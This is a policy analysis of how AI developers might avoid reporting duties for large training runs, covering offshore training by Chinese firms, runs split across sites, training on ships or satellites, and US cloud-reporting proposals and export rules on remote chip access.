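US procurement law generally bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that have moved their incorporation abroad but kept largely the same owners, with exceptions for some corporate groups that do substantial business in their new home country. The ban would discourage a developer that sells to the Pentagon from reincorporating abroad, but would matter little to one that sells only to consumers.

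A developer is unlikely to leave the United States over a report alone, because it could lose its American investors, staff and government contracts. It could keep all of these by training through a foreign subsidiary, so the subsidiary gap is the most urgent one to close. Developers would have more reason to leave if they expected the reports to lead to licensing, or feared that the government would leak their plans, because leaving could then spare them much more than paperwork.

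## How could a developer escape a territory-based duty?

A developer can escape a territory-based duty by training on computers in another country, without changing its owners, legal home or staff. Chinese developers already train abroad on a large scale, although they went there for American chips and not to avoid reporting. A developer could also divide a run among several sites so that none of them reaches the threshold. In principle, it could put the computers on a ship or a satellite.

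### Chinese developers on rented chips abroad

US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Chinese companies can't easily replace them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese customers owned 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

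For years the controls covered shipments of chips but mostly did not cover remote use. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese magazine Caijing, explains that a Chinese company could generally rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia without breaking American law, as long as the chips stayed there. The company would break the law if it was on a US blacklist and had no license, or if it hid its real owner behind a shell company. A US rule has restricted such rentals since November 19, 2026.

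The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers (carried by The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). The report relied on two people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to OODA Loop's article of the same title. They said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. TechSpot reported that the companies used foreign-owned data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

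Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites two deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell. The Wall Street Journal reported a larger plan that would give ByteDance the use of roughly 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. According to AInauten's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, the Singapore company Aolani Cloud buys the chips from Nvidia, and the project will cost more than $2.5 billion.

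A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The table shows how long each customer would need to reach 10^26 operations if all its chips worked on one model at 40% of their top speed.

| Customer | Cloud or location | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells (assumed to be B200s) | About 18 months |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | About 12 weeks |
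| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | About 5 weeks |

INF Tech's chips are too few for a frontier run, as Tan also points out. ByteDance's chips would be enough for a run above the American threshold for training runs. But Malaysia would not learn of them from a cluster register that used the American cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, because their combined top speed is only about 8 × 10^19.

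The evidence about particular runs is weaker than the evidence about chips. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have also found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces could identify the type of chip, but not the country where it was running. Moonshot may even have had Blackwell chips in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract for 32 servers there, though Moonshot disputes the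 documents.

Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that they rent the computing power of 670,000 to 9 million Nvidia H100 chips. The low end, which she thinks is more likely, is about the capacity of Amazon's data center complex in New Carlisle. Her range includes machines in the United States, and the companies may use much of the capacity to run models for users instead of training them.

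### How much does this show about moving a run?

The Chinese case shows that a developer can keep its engineers in Beijing and its registration unchanged while renting machines elsewhere from a company that already has a building, chips and power. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. A developer may therefore need to plan well ahead, but each run takes little paperwork once it has a contract.

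A territory-based duty in China would therefore miss these runs, and one in Malaysia would cover only those that took place there. By November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe too (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reported that the company mainly wanted machines to serve users but also asked about training clusters.

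But these companies went abroad for chips they couldn't buy at home, which is a much stronger motive than a reporting duty would supply. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with its plans cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An American developer that moved a run to Malaysia would save a few hundred hours of form-filling, but it would be leaving the country that has the most AI chips. The Chinese case shows that such a move is possible, but it is little evidence of whether a reporting duty alone would prompt one.

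One detail suggests that developers care who can watch them. Until the November rule, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they probably preferred other countries because the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence within its own borders. His inference is the closest thing in this case to evidence that scrutiny affects where a developer trains, though spying by a rival government is a greater worry than a confidential report to a regulator.

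### What keeps a run in one place?

A large run needs a great deal of electricity, and a new power supply can take years to build. A developer can avoid that wait by renting a site that someone else has already built. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data center capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures cited by Wallstreetcn. That could power about 1.7 million H100s, although other kinds of computing will use some of it. The research firm SemiAnalysis found similar growth in the Middle East, India and Brazil.

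Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reports that land and electricity are among the main things that draw both American and Chinese companies to Southeast Asia. But Satariano and Wu (2026), in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, report that new data centres strain local resources in Malaysia. A host country that runs short of power may stop approving them.

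American companies are already building data centers abroad that are large enough for a frontier run. Tan puts investment by large American cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt could run over 700,000 H100s, which would roughly match the computing power at New Carlisle, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. These sites may mostly serve nearby customers, but a developer that already has machines abroad can move a run to them for much less than it would cost to build a new data center.

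Access to chips limits where Chinese developers can train more than electricity does. After the November rule, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Chinese companies had anticipated the restrictions and rushed to secure capacity beforehand, as The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported. American developers face fewer obstacles, since some of the new license requirements exempt buyers headquartered in the United States. They may now find it easier to rent capacity in the region, because operators there are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times.

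Training data is usually easy to move abroad. At about four bytes per token, 25 trillion tokens of text take up about 100 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in less than a day. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, are only 4 terabytes and would take under an hour to send back over the same connection. Video takes up far more space, but a developer can ship it on disks. The law may be a greater obstacle than bandwidth, because some countries restrict the export of personal data.

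Developers don't have to train a model near its users. Data center staff told Caijing that many Chinese companies now train abroad and use data centers at home to serve their users, which takes less computing power. Distance matters somewhat more for serving, because users notice delays.

Security is probably the main reason an American developer would keep its largest runs at home. The weights of a frontier model are worth billions of dollars, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer that trains abroad must trust the site's guards and technicians, and a government that could seize the machines. It can reduce the risk by owning the building and sending its own staff, but that makes the move slower and more expensive. The risk matters less to a developer with a less valuable model.

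### Splitting a run across sites

A developer can also keep every site below the threshold. The interim test in the 2023 order, as published in the Federal Register, counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Two linked data centers, each with a top speed of 8 × 10^19 operations per second, would have counted as two clusters below the limit of 10^20.

BIS dropped those words from its proposed regulation in the Federal Register (2024) but still required "data center networking" faster than 300 gigabits per second. A developer could argue that a cable between two cities is not data center networking, or use a slower cable.

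A training run can still be practical over a slower link. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange what their copies have learned. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, one exchange might involve 4 terabytes, which takes 320 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. If each training step took 20 seconds, sites that made an exchange after every step would spend most of their time waiting. With an exchange every 100 steps, they would wait 320 seconds for every 2,000 seconds of work, leaving the machines idle only about 14% of the time. However, the copies may diverge between exchanges, making the finished model worse.

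By 2026, large developers had trained single models across several of their own data centers, connected by dedicated high-speed fiber. Researchers had also found that smaller models train well even when the machines exchange data much less often. The publicly known runs over ordinary internet connections remain far below 10^26 operations. A company that owns several large sites can therefore split a frontier run between them today, with some extra engineering, but a group with only scattered machines probably can't.

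A developer can also use the sites one after another, stopping the run in one country, copying the saved state of the training to another and continuing there. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, that state might take up 24 terabytes and take a little over five hours to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The run takes longer because only one site works at a time, but the sites can't end up with different versions of the model.

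Suppose a developer divides a run of 3 × 10^26 operations equally among four sites, each with a top speed of 8 × 10^19 operations per second. Each site performs 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which takes about 27 days at 40% of top speed, or about a month including waiting time. The table shows whether four possible triggers would require a report if each country applied them within its own territory.

| Trigger | Four neighboring data centers with fast links | Four distant sites in one country with slow links | Four sites in four countries with slow links |
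|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order's cluster test | No | No | No |
| 2024 proposal's cluster test | Yes | No | No |
| More than 10^26 operations inside the country | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any part, inside the country, of a run above 10^26 in total | Yes | Yes | Yes, in all four |

Splitting a run gets around both cluster tests, but not a trigger based on the run's total operations, because dividing the work doesn't reduce the total. The law has to count operations abroad as well, or the developer can avoid the duty by moving part of the run abroad. A sensible rule might exempt a site that performs only a tiny share of the run, so that a brief test on a few machines doesn't require a report.

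A threshold based on total compute is also easier to escape when the rule adds a second condition. The 2023 order's separate interim test for foreign customers of American cloud providers required both more than 10^26 operations and a sufficiently large cluster in a single data center. A customer that split a run among smaller sites would have fallen outside the test, however large the run.

Enforcing a trigger based on a run's total compute is harder, because each cloud operator sees only its own part of the run. Tan warns that foreign customers could spread a frontier run over several data centers to hide its size. If the developer didn't report the run, governments would have to compare their operators' reports to detect it.

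### Computers at sea

A data center on a barge is in the coastal state's territory if the barge is in a harbor or the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Farther out, to 200 nautical miles, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the coastal state jurisdiction over installations built for economic purposes. This probably includes a floating data center fixed to the seabed, but it is less clear whether it includes a ship that moves under its own power.

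On the high seas, a ship is generally under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it. Lawmakers who imposed a reporting duty on anyone who trains a model "in Liberia" would have to specify whether it covers ships that fly the Liberian flag. If it did, a ship in the middle of the Atlantic would be covered because of where it is registered rather than where its computers are, and its owner could avoid the duty by registering it in another country.

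Shipowners can choose a flag fairly freely, since Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands all register ships for foreign owners. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but in the *Saiga* case of 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states can't use this requirement to challenge the validity of a registration. A developer with compute on a ship could therefore pick a flag much as it picks a place of incorporation, and the territory-based duty would share the main weakness of the American nationality-based one.

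Practical problems make a ship an unlikely way to escape the duty for now. Running 100,000 H100s takes 130 megawatts, more than the engines of most cruise ships produce. The ship would also need fuel or another source of power, cooling, spare parts and a good data connection. Renting a building in another country would be a far cheaper way to avoid a report.

### Computers in orbit

No country can own territory in outer space. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives the state that registers a space object jurisdiction and control over it. A satellite used to train a model would therefore be under the law of its state of registry, even while it passed over other countries.

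Satellite owners have less choice of registry than shipowners. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" can register a satellite. This is a state that launches the satellite or arranges its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. If a French company paid for a launch from Florida, both France and the United States might qualify, and they would have to agree which one registered the satellite. In practice, the registering state is often the operator's home state. A rule based on the location of computers would then depend largely on the operator's nationality when the computers are on a satellite.

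A territory-based duty would cover training in orbit only if the legislature wrote it to do so. BIS's 2024 proposal defined the United States as the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five island territories, and did not mention ships or satellites. A duty that used this definition would not cover training on a US-registered satellite. US patent law offers a better model. It treats an invention used on a space object under US jurisdiction as used within the United States, unless the object is on a foreign register. A reporting law could treat training runs the same way.

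Companies have begun to plan for computing in orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025, and Google has announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. None of these projects yet provides a site for a frontier run. Generating 130 megawatts would require about a third of a square kilometer of solar panels, even if they converted 30% of sunlight into electricity. Spreading the machines over many satellites would also bring back the problem of exchanging data between distant sites.

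The operator would still need governments to license its launches, radio frequencies and ground stations, and a government could make reporting a condition of those licenses. But officials can't visit a satellite to count its chips or read its logs, so a right to inspect would be of little use once it was in orbit. They would have to count the chips before launch and rely on the operator's records afterwards.

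## Can the duty be placed on the cloud operator, or follow the chips?

A government that cannot bind the developer may still be able to bind the company that rents out the computers, or attach conditions to the chips inside them. The United States has tried both. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report their foreign customers' large training runs, but the proposal never took effect. Since November 19, 2026, an export rule has required a license to supply advanced AI chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but it does not require anyone to report a training run.

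### What the 2023 order asked of cloud companies

Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to impose duties on developers and cluster owners. For cloud companies, section 4.2(c) used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a national emergency he has declared. The emergency dates from 2015 and concerns cyberattacks from abroad. Officials already worried that foreign hackers rented American servers to disguise their attacks. The order added the concern that a foreign customer would use such servers to train a model that could help with attacks.

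The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a reporting duty for "United States Infrastructure as a Service Providers". Infrastructure as a service is cloud computing in which customers rent processors, storage and networks to run their own software. A provider would have to report when a foreign person did business with it to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run, and the department could ask for more. The customer would have no duty to report.

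Some foreign customers buy American cloud services through a local reseller, which the US government can't easily regulate. The order dealt with this through contracts. An American provider would have to bar a foreign reseller from offering its service unless the reseller reported every large run by a foreign customer, and the provider would pass those reports to the department. If a Malaysian reseller didn't report a large run by a developer in Jakarta, the US government might never collect a fine from it, but the reseller could lose its supply of American computing power.

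Under Section 4.2(d), providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of their foreign customers and kept records such as means of payment and internet addresses.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

The Commerce Department published its proposal in the Federal Register on January 29, 2024, as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Much of it concerned identity checks on foreign customers, which President Trump had ordered in January 2021. The part on AI would have required a cloud provider to report a transaction with a foreign person once it had "knowledge" that the transaction resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model.

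The provider would have had 15 calendar days to file. A foreign reseller would also have had 15 calendar days to report to its American provider, which would have had to forward the report within 30 days of the transaction. BIS's later proposal for developers was slower because it called for quarterly notices.

Each report would have covered the customer's identity and means of payment, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's security practices, including how it protects the model weights. The provider would have had to ask the customer for much of this, but it could have checked the estimated number of operations against the chips and hours it billed for.

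The proposal did not set a number of operations. The department planned to publish the technical conditions for a covered model separately and update them as the technology changed.

The penalties were far heavier than the $10,000 maximum fine that backed BIS's rule for developers. The emergency-powers act allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. Renting enough H100s for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs just over $400 million, so a provider that hid such a run could have owed more than $800 million.

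### Which providers and customers did it cover?

A provider counted as American if it was a "United States person". The definition closely matched the one BIS used for developers eight months later, but it covered "any person located in the United States", which included companies as well as individuals. A French cloud company with a data center and staff in Virginia would therefore probably have had to report its foreign customers' runs.

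The definition of an American cloud *product* also combined nationality with territory. It covered any service that a US person owned, wherever the machines were, and any service operated on US territory, whoever owned it. A Delaware company that rented out its own machines in Norway would therefore have had to report a French customer's run there. Neither BIS's rule for developers nor a US duty tied to the location of the compute would have covered that run.

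Foreign subsidiaries were again a weak point, because the definition mentioned branches but not subsidiaries. A subsidiary organized under Irish law was therefore not itself a United States person. If it resold its American parent's service, it could have counted as a foreign reseller, which would have had to report to the parent. If it owned its machines and rented them out under its own contracts, it could have argued that it was neither an American provider nor a reseller. Large cloud companies often hold their foreign data centers through local companies. Amazon, for example, has a subsidiary called Amazon Data Services Ireland. To cover such subsidiaries reliably, the department would have needed a test based on ownership or control.

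The cloud proposal defined a "foreign person" as anyone who was not a United States person, which included an American developer's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS's rule for developers would have missed that subsidiary, but under the cloud proposal, an American cloud company that rented it enough machines for a large run would have had to report the run.

The operator would not have reported a run that the American parent made in its own name, because the parent was not a foreign customer. BIS would have learned of that run from the parent itself, as the developer. Together, the department's two proposals would have covered most large runs on machines rented from American cloud companies, but not runs by foreign developers on machines they owned. For example, a French company that bought a cluster and installed it in Virginia for its own use would have been neither a covered U.S. person under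 BIS's rule nor a cloud customer.

Comments on the cloud proposal closed on April 29, 2024, and the department is not known to have issued a final rule. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left in place his own 2021 order on identity checks. Under a rule based on that order alone, the government could learn who rents American machines, but not necessarily what they train on them.

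### How many foreign data centers do American companies run?

A duty on American cloud companies is useful abroad only if they run a large share of the world's data centers. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure that share with a dataset of 775 projects outside the United States. They found that American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value because American projects tend to be much larger. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 27% of projects and 56% of value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which accounted for 5% of the value.

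The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries in mid-2024 and found some in 123. They first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, one standard question about each country, then turned to Google and industry databases if it found nothing clear. They took the data from the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports rather than from the tool's summaries, and checked each entry by hand. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

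Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study uses investment value to estimate computing power. This estimate is rough because land, construction and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others, and large buyers get discounts. The $360 billion total also includes projects that were only planned in 2024, and companies may never build some of them.

The largest gap in the data is the identity of the operators. Projects with no identified operator make up 53% of the total and 36% of the investment value. American companies' share of the total value is 48% if they run none of those projects and 84% if they run all of them. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75%, but the unidentified projects may not follow the same pattern, because journalists may be more likely to name Amazon or Microsoft than a small local firm.

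Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government has some legal hold on

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76,

or about 76% of the world's capacity. For AI data centers, the same calculation gives 80%. The two inputs don't match well, however. The 54% comes from a count of "hyperscale" data centers, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies, while the 775 projects also include national supercomputers and small government clouds. The authors themselves call the result an initial estimate. Poor data on China may make it too high.

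Even if the 76% figure is accurate, a cloud duty might not reveal 76% of large training runs. The study assigns operators by the location of their headquarters, so it counts Amazon's Irish subsidiary as American, which the 2024 proposal might not have done. Its list of American operators also includes Equinix, which is best known for colocation, where the building's operator sees little of what its tenants do. Some of the largest operators also train their own models. Google trains Gemini in its own data centers, so a duty triggered by a customer's order would miss those runs wherever they took place.

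Foreign developers could also avoid a report by choosing a cloud company from another country. That would be inconvenient for many of them, because a few American companies dominate the market for rented computing power, followed by Alibaba and Tencent. But smaller cloud companies now rent out large clusters, and a developer could look for one in Europe or Asia to avoid reports to Washington. Host governments may also object, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with them before using American operators in this way.

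### Why renting a chip was not an export

A duty that followed the chips would not depend on who ran the data center. The chips were American designs in every AI project in the 775-project dataset for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the graphics processors. The Norwegian or Malaysian cloud companies that an operator-based duty misses very likely use American-designed chips too.

The US government already claims authority over most of these chips wherever they are. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but most are made in Taiwan. US export regulations cover them through the "foreign direct product" rule, which extends American control to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* applied this control to advanced chips "destined to any location worldwide", and the November 2026 rule keeps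 that scope, according to Morrison Foerster.

For years, however, this authority covered moving the chips but not using them remotely. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through a cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

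The reasoning depends on what crosses the border, because export controls apply to goods, software and technical knowledge. An engineer in Beijing who runs a job on a chip in Malaysia sends instructions and data and receives results, but the chip stays in Malaysia and the engineer doesn't obtain the means of making one. BIS similarly took the view that foreigners could remotely use software on American servers without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

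This made sense when the worry was that someone might copy a computer or take it apart. It makes less sense for AI training, where the valuable product is the trained model, which the customer can download. Chinese developers took advantage of this gap by renting computing power in Southeast Asia.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control the chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on January 15, 2025, would have required a license to ship advanced chips to almost any country, with broad exemptions for 18 close allies. Most other countries would have faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s over several years, unless the chips went to data center operators that the bureau had approved in advance. Those operators would have had to accept security and reporting conditions.

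The rule also created an export control on the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same as in the reporting rule for developers. The control could extend to weights produced abroad on American-controlled chips, which would have given Washington some authority over the finished model because of the chips' origin. But it applied only when someone moved the weights to another country or user, so a company that trained a model in Norway and kept the weights there would not have had to tell BIS.

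Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A worldwide scheme based on chips thus failed for political reasons before anyone could test whether it worked. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of the earlier rule, including the control on model weights.

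### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule leaves the 2009 opinion partly intact, because renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. But the rule requires a license to supply the chips to a data center that will rent them to certain customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments.

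The license requirement is in section 744.24 of the export regulations. It covers advanced AI chips bound for a data center, in any country, that will provide a "significant volume of computing power", directly or indirectly, to a company from Macau or from a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China and Russia. It applies to anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country, if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to such a data center. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by declining to ask.

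The customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is treated like the parent. A company that moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no parent elsewhere would seem to pass the test, even if its founders and technology came from China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers and chip exporters must also investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons from the listed countries.

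The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive. US export regulations count a change in an item's user or use as a transfer within a country, even if nobody moves the item. A Malaysian data center that bought its chips to serve local banks would need a license before renting a large number of them to a Chinese developer. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale.

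Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. That exemption may be hard to enforce, because a customer could rent machines to recommend videos and later use the same machines to train a language model, and the operator would have to notice the change.

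Several details may still change. BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

### A threshold of about 760 chips

Access is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure US export controls use to compare AI chips. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip can use several lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them. TPP counts operations the way BIS's 2024 proposal did and, like the proposal, excludes speed gains from sparsity.

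The multiplication by bit length makes different kinds of chips comparable. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same score:

990 × 16 = 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 TPP.

The threshold therefore corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

At 16-bit precision, those chips have a combined top speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If they average 40% of it, they perform 3 × 10^17, and the time they need for 10^26 operations is

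10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten and a half years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve that, but no developer would plan a frontier run that lasted five years. A site of this size draws about one megawatt. Its top speed is less than a hundredth of the 10^20 operations per second at which the 2024 proposal would have made a cluster reportable.

The threshold is low because BIS wants to limit both frontier training and the use of finished models for military and intelligence purposes, including cyberattacks and weapons development, and 760 H100s can serve a model to many users or fine-tune an existing one. The known Chinese deals in the region are far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia come to about 83 million TPP if they are B200s, or seven times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would come to more than 100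 times the threshold.

Customers can't easily get around the limit by spreading their work across sites, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description doesn't include a minimum connection speed, unlike BIS's 2024 definition of a cluster, which sets one of 300 gigabits per second, so two sites with a slow link could count as one.

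A customer might still rent from unconnected companies and link the machines through its own software. If it kept every site at the threshold, each could contribute only about 4.7 × 10^24 operations in 180 days, so it would need 22 sites to complete 10^26 operations in that time. Coordinating a frontier run across 22 small clusters under different owners would be much harder than splitting one among four large data centers.

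It is less clear how to add up the computing power that several customers rent at one site. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same operator. Each has about 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit, but together they have nearly 16 million. BIS's explanation refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how to aggregate to be key topics for public comment. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

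### The reports on American users abroad

The November rule does contain one reporting duty, as a condition of the exemption that lets American companies receive advanced chips without a license in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips files them. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these five countries will pass chips on, and Stan writes that US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

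Suppose an American developer has 50,000 B200s delivered to its own data center in Johor. BIS could use a report on the shipment to estimate what the developer could do with them. At 40% of top speed, the chips would perform 4.5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 26 days. As with a register of clusters, BIS would know that the developer could carry out a large run there, but not whether it had.

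These reports also cover only new movements of chips to five countries. If the same developer had installed its machines in Johor in 2025, or sent the new ones to Norway, the rule would not require a report on them.

### What each rule would tell the government

The table applies the 2024 cloud proposal and the November 2026 rule to seven training runs above 10^26 operations, as if the proposal had taken effect. All but the last run use Nvidia chips.

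| Who trains, and on whose machines | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A French company, on an American cloud company's machines in Virginia | Cloud company reports the run | No license or report |
| A French company, on machines in Norway that an American cloud company owns directly | Cloud company reports the run | No license or report |
| A French company, in its own data center in Norway | No report | No license or report |
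| A Delaware company, on its own new machines in Malaysia | No report | Report on the shipment of chips, not on the run |
| The Delaware company's Singapore subsidiary, on an American cloud company's machines in Japan | Cloud company reports the run | No license or report |
| A Beijing company, on a Malaysian cloud company's machines | No report, unless the Malaysian company is reselling an American service | License needed |
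| A Beijing company, on Huawei chips in China | No report | No license or report in practice |

The November rule gives the government the most information about the Beijing company in Malaysia. A license is stronger than a report because the application has to name the user and explain the intended use, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions. But this works only if someone applies. A Malaysian operator that expects a refusal will probably turn the Chinese customer away, and the developer may train elsewhere, perhaps at home on Huawei's chips. In that case, the United States would have made the run harder but would know less about it.

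By contrast, an American developer can train in Johor without a license. BIS may receive a list of the developer's chips, but the rule doesn't require the company to disclose a training run.

### Turning the chip rule into a reporting duty

BIS could use the same tools to create a reporting duty. It could require a license for every large shipment of advanced chips and waive the requirement for any data center that promised to report training runs above 10^26 operations, whoever the customer was. The exemption for American users in the five countries already lets exporters avoid the license by filing reports. BIS would only have to change what the reports contain and which countries are covered.

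Such a duty could start at a much higher threshold than the November rule's. A site needs about 8,000 H100s, or about 127 million TPP, to perform 10^26 operations within a year at 40% of top speed. BIS could set the threshold at 120 million, ten times the present figure, and still cover any single site able to finish a run of that size in a little over a year. The present figure, equal to about 760 H100s, would also cover many small data centers that could not. The higher threshold would need a rule for linked sites, or a developer could divide a run among several data centers just below it.

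This design would cover the French company in its own Norwegian data center, which neither BIS's 2024 rule for developers nor the cloud proposal would have done. It would also have a firmer legal basis for action abroad than the Defense Production Act provides, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 expressly covers re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, by foreigners as well as Americans. A court would have less reason to presume that Congress meant to regulate only conduct in the United States.

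But that law authorizes controls on the movement and use of goods, and a company could argue that it does not authorize a general survey of AI development. BIS would have a stronger legal case if the buyer accepted the reporting condition when it received the chips than if BIS demanded reports about chips it had allowed a Norwegian company to import years earlier without any condition. A new duty would therefore take effect gradually, as data centers replaced their chips.

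BIS would enforce the duty mainly through its control over future chip sales. It can't fine a Norwegian company that has no assets in the United States as easily as it can fine Amazon, but it can stop that company from buying more American chips. Most data center operators want each new generation, so the threat is serious. BIS officers also visit foreign buyers, with the host government's agreement, to check that goods are where they should be. If BIS has been unable to check a company, it can restrict sales to it. On these visits, officers could confirm the number of chips, but not what the chips had computed.

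Foreign governments would probably object, as they did to the AI Diffusion Rule. A French developer training a model in Norway would have to report it to Washington because the chips depended on American technology. Ryngaert's doubt about weak territorial links applies here, though less strongly than it would to chips that had passed through several owners, because the data center would have agreed to the condition. The November rule goes further in pressing other countries to cooperate, with a warning that those that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new license requirements.

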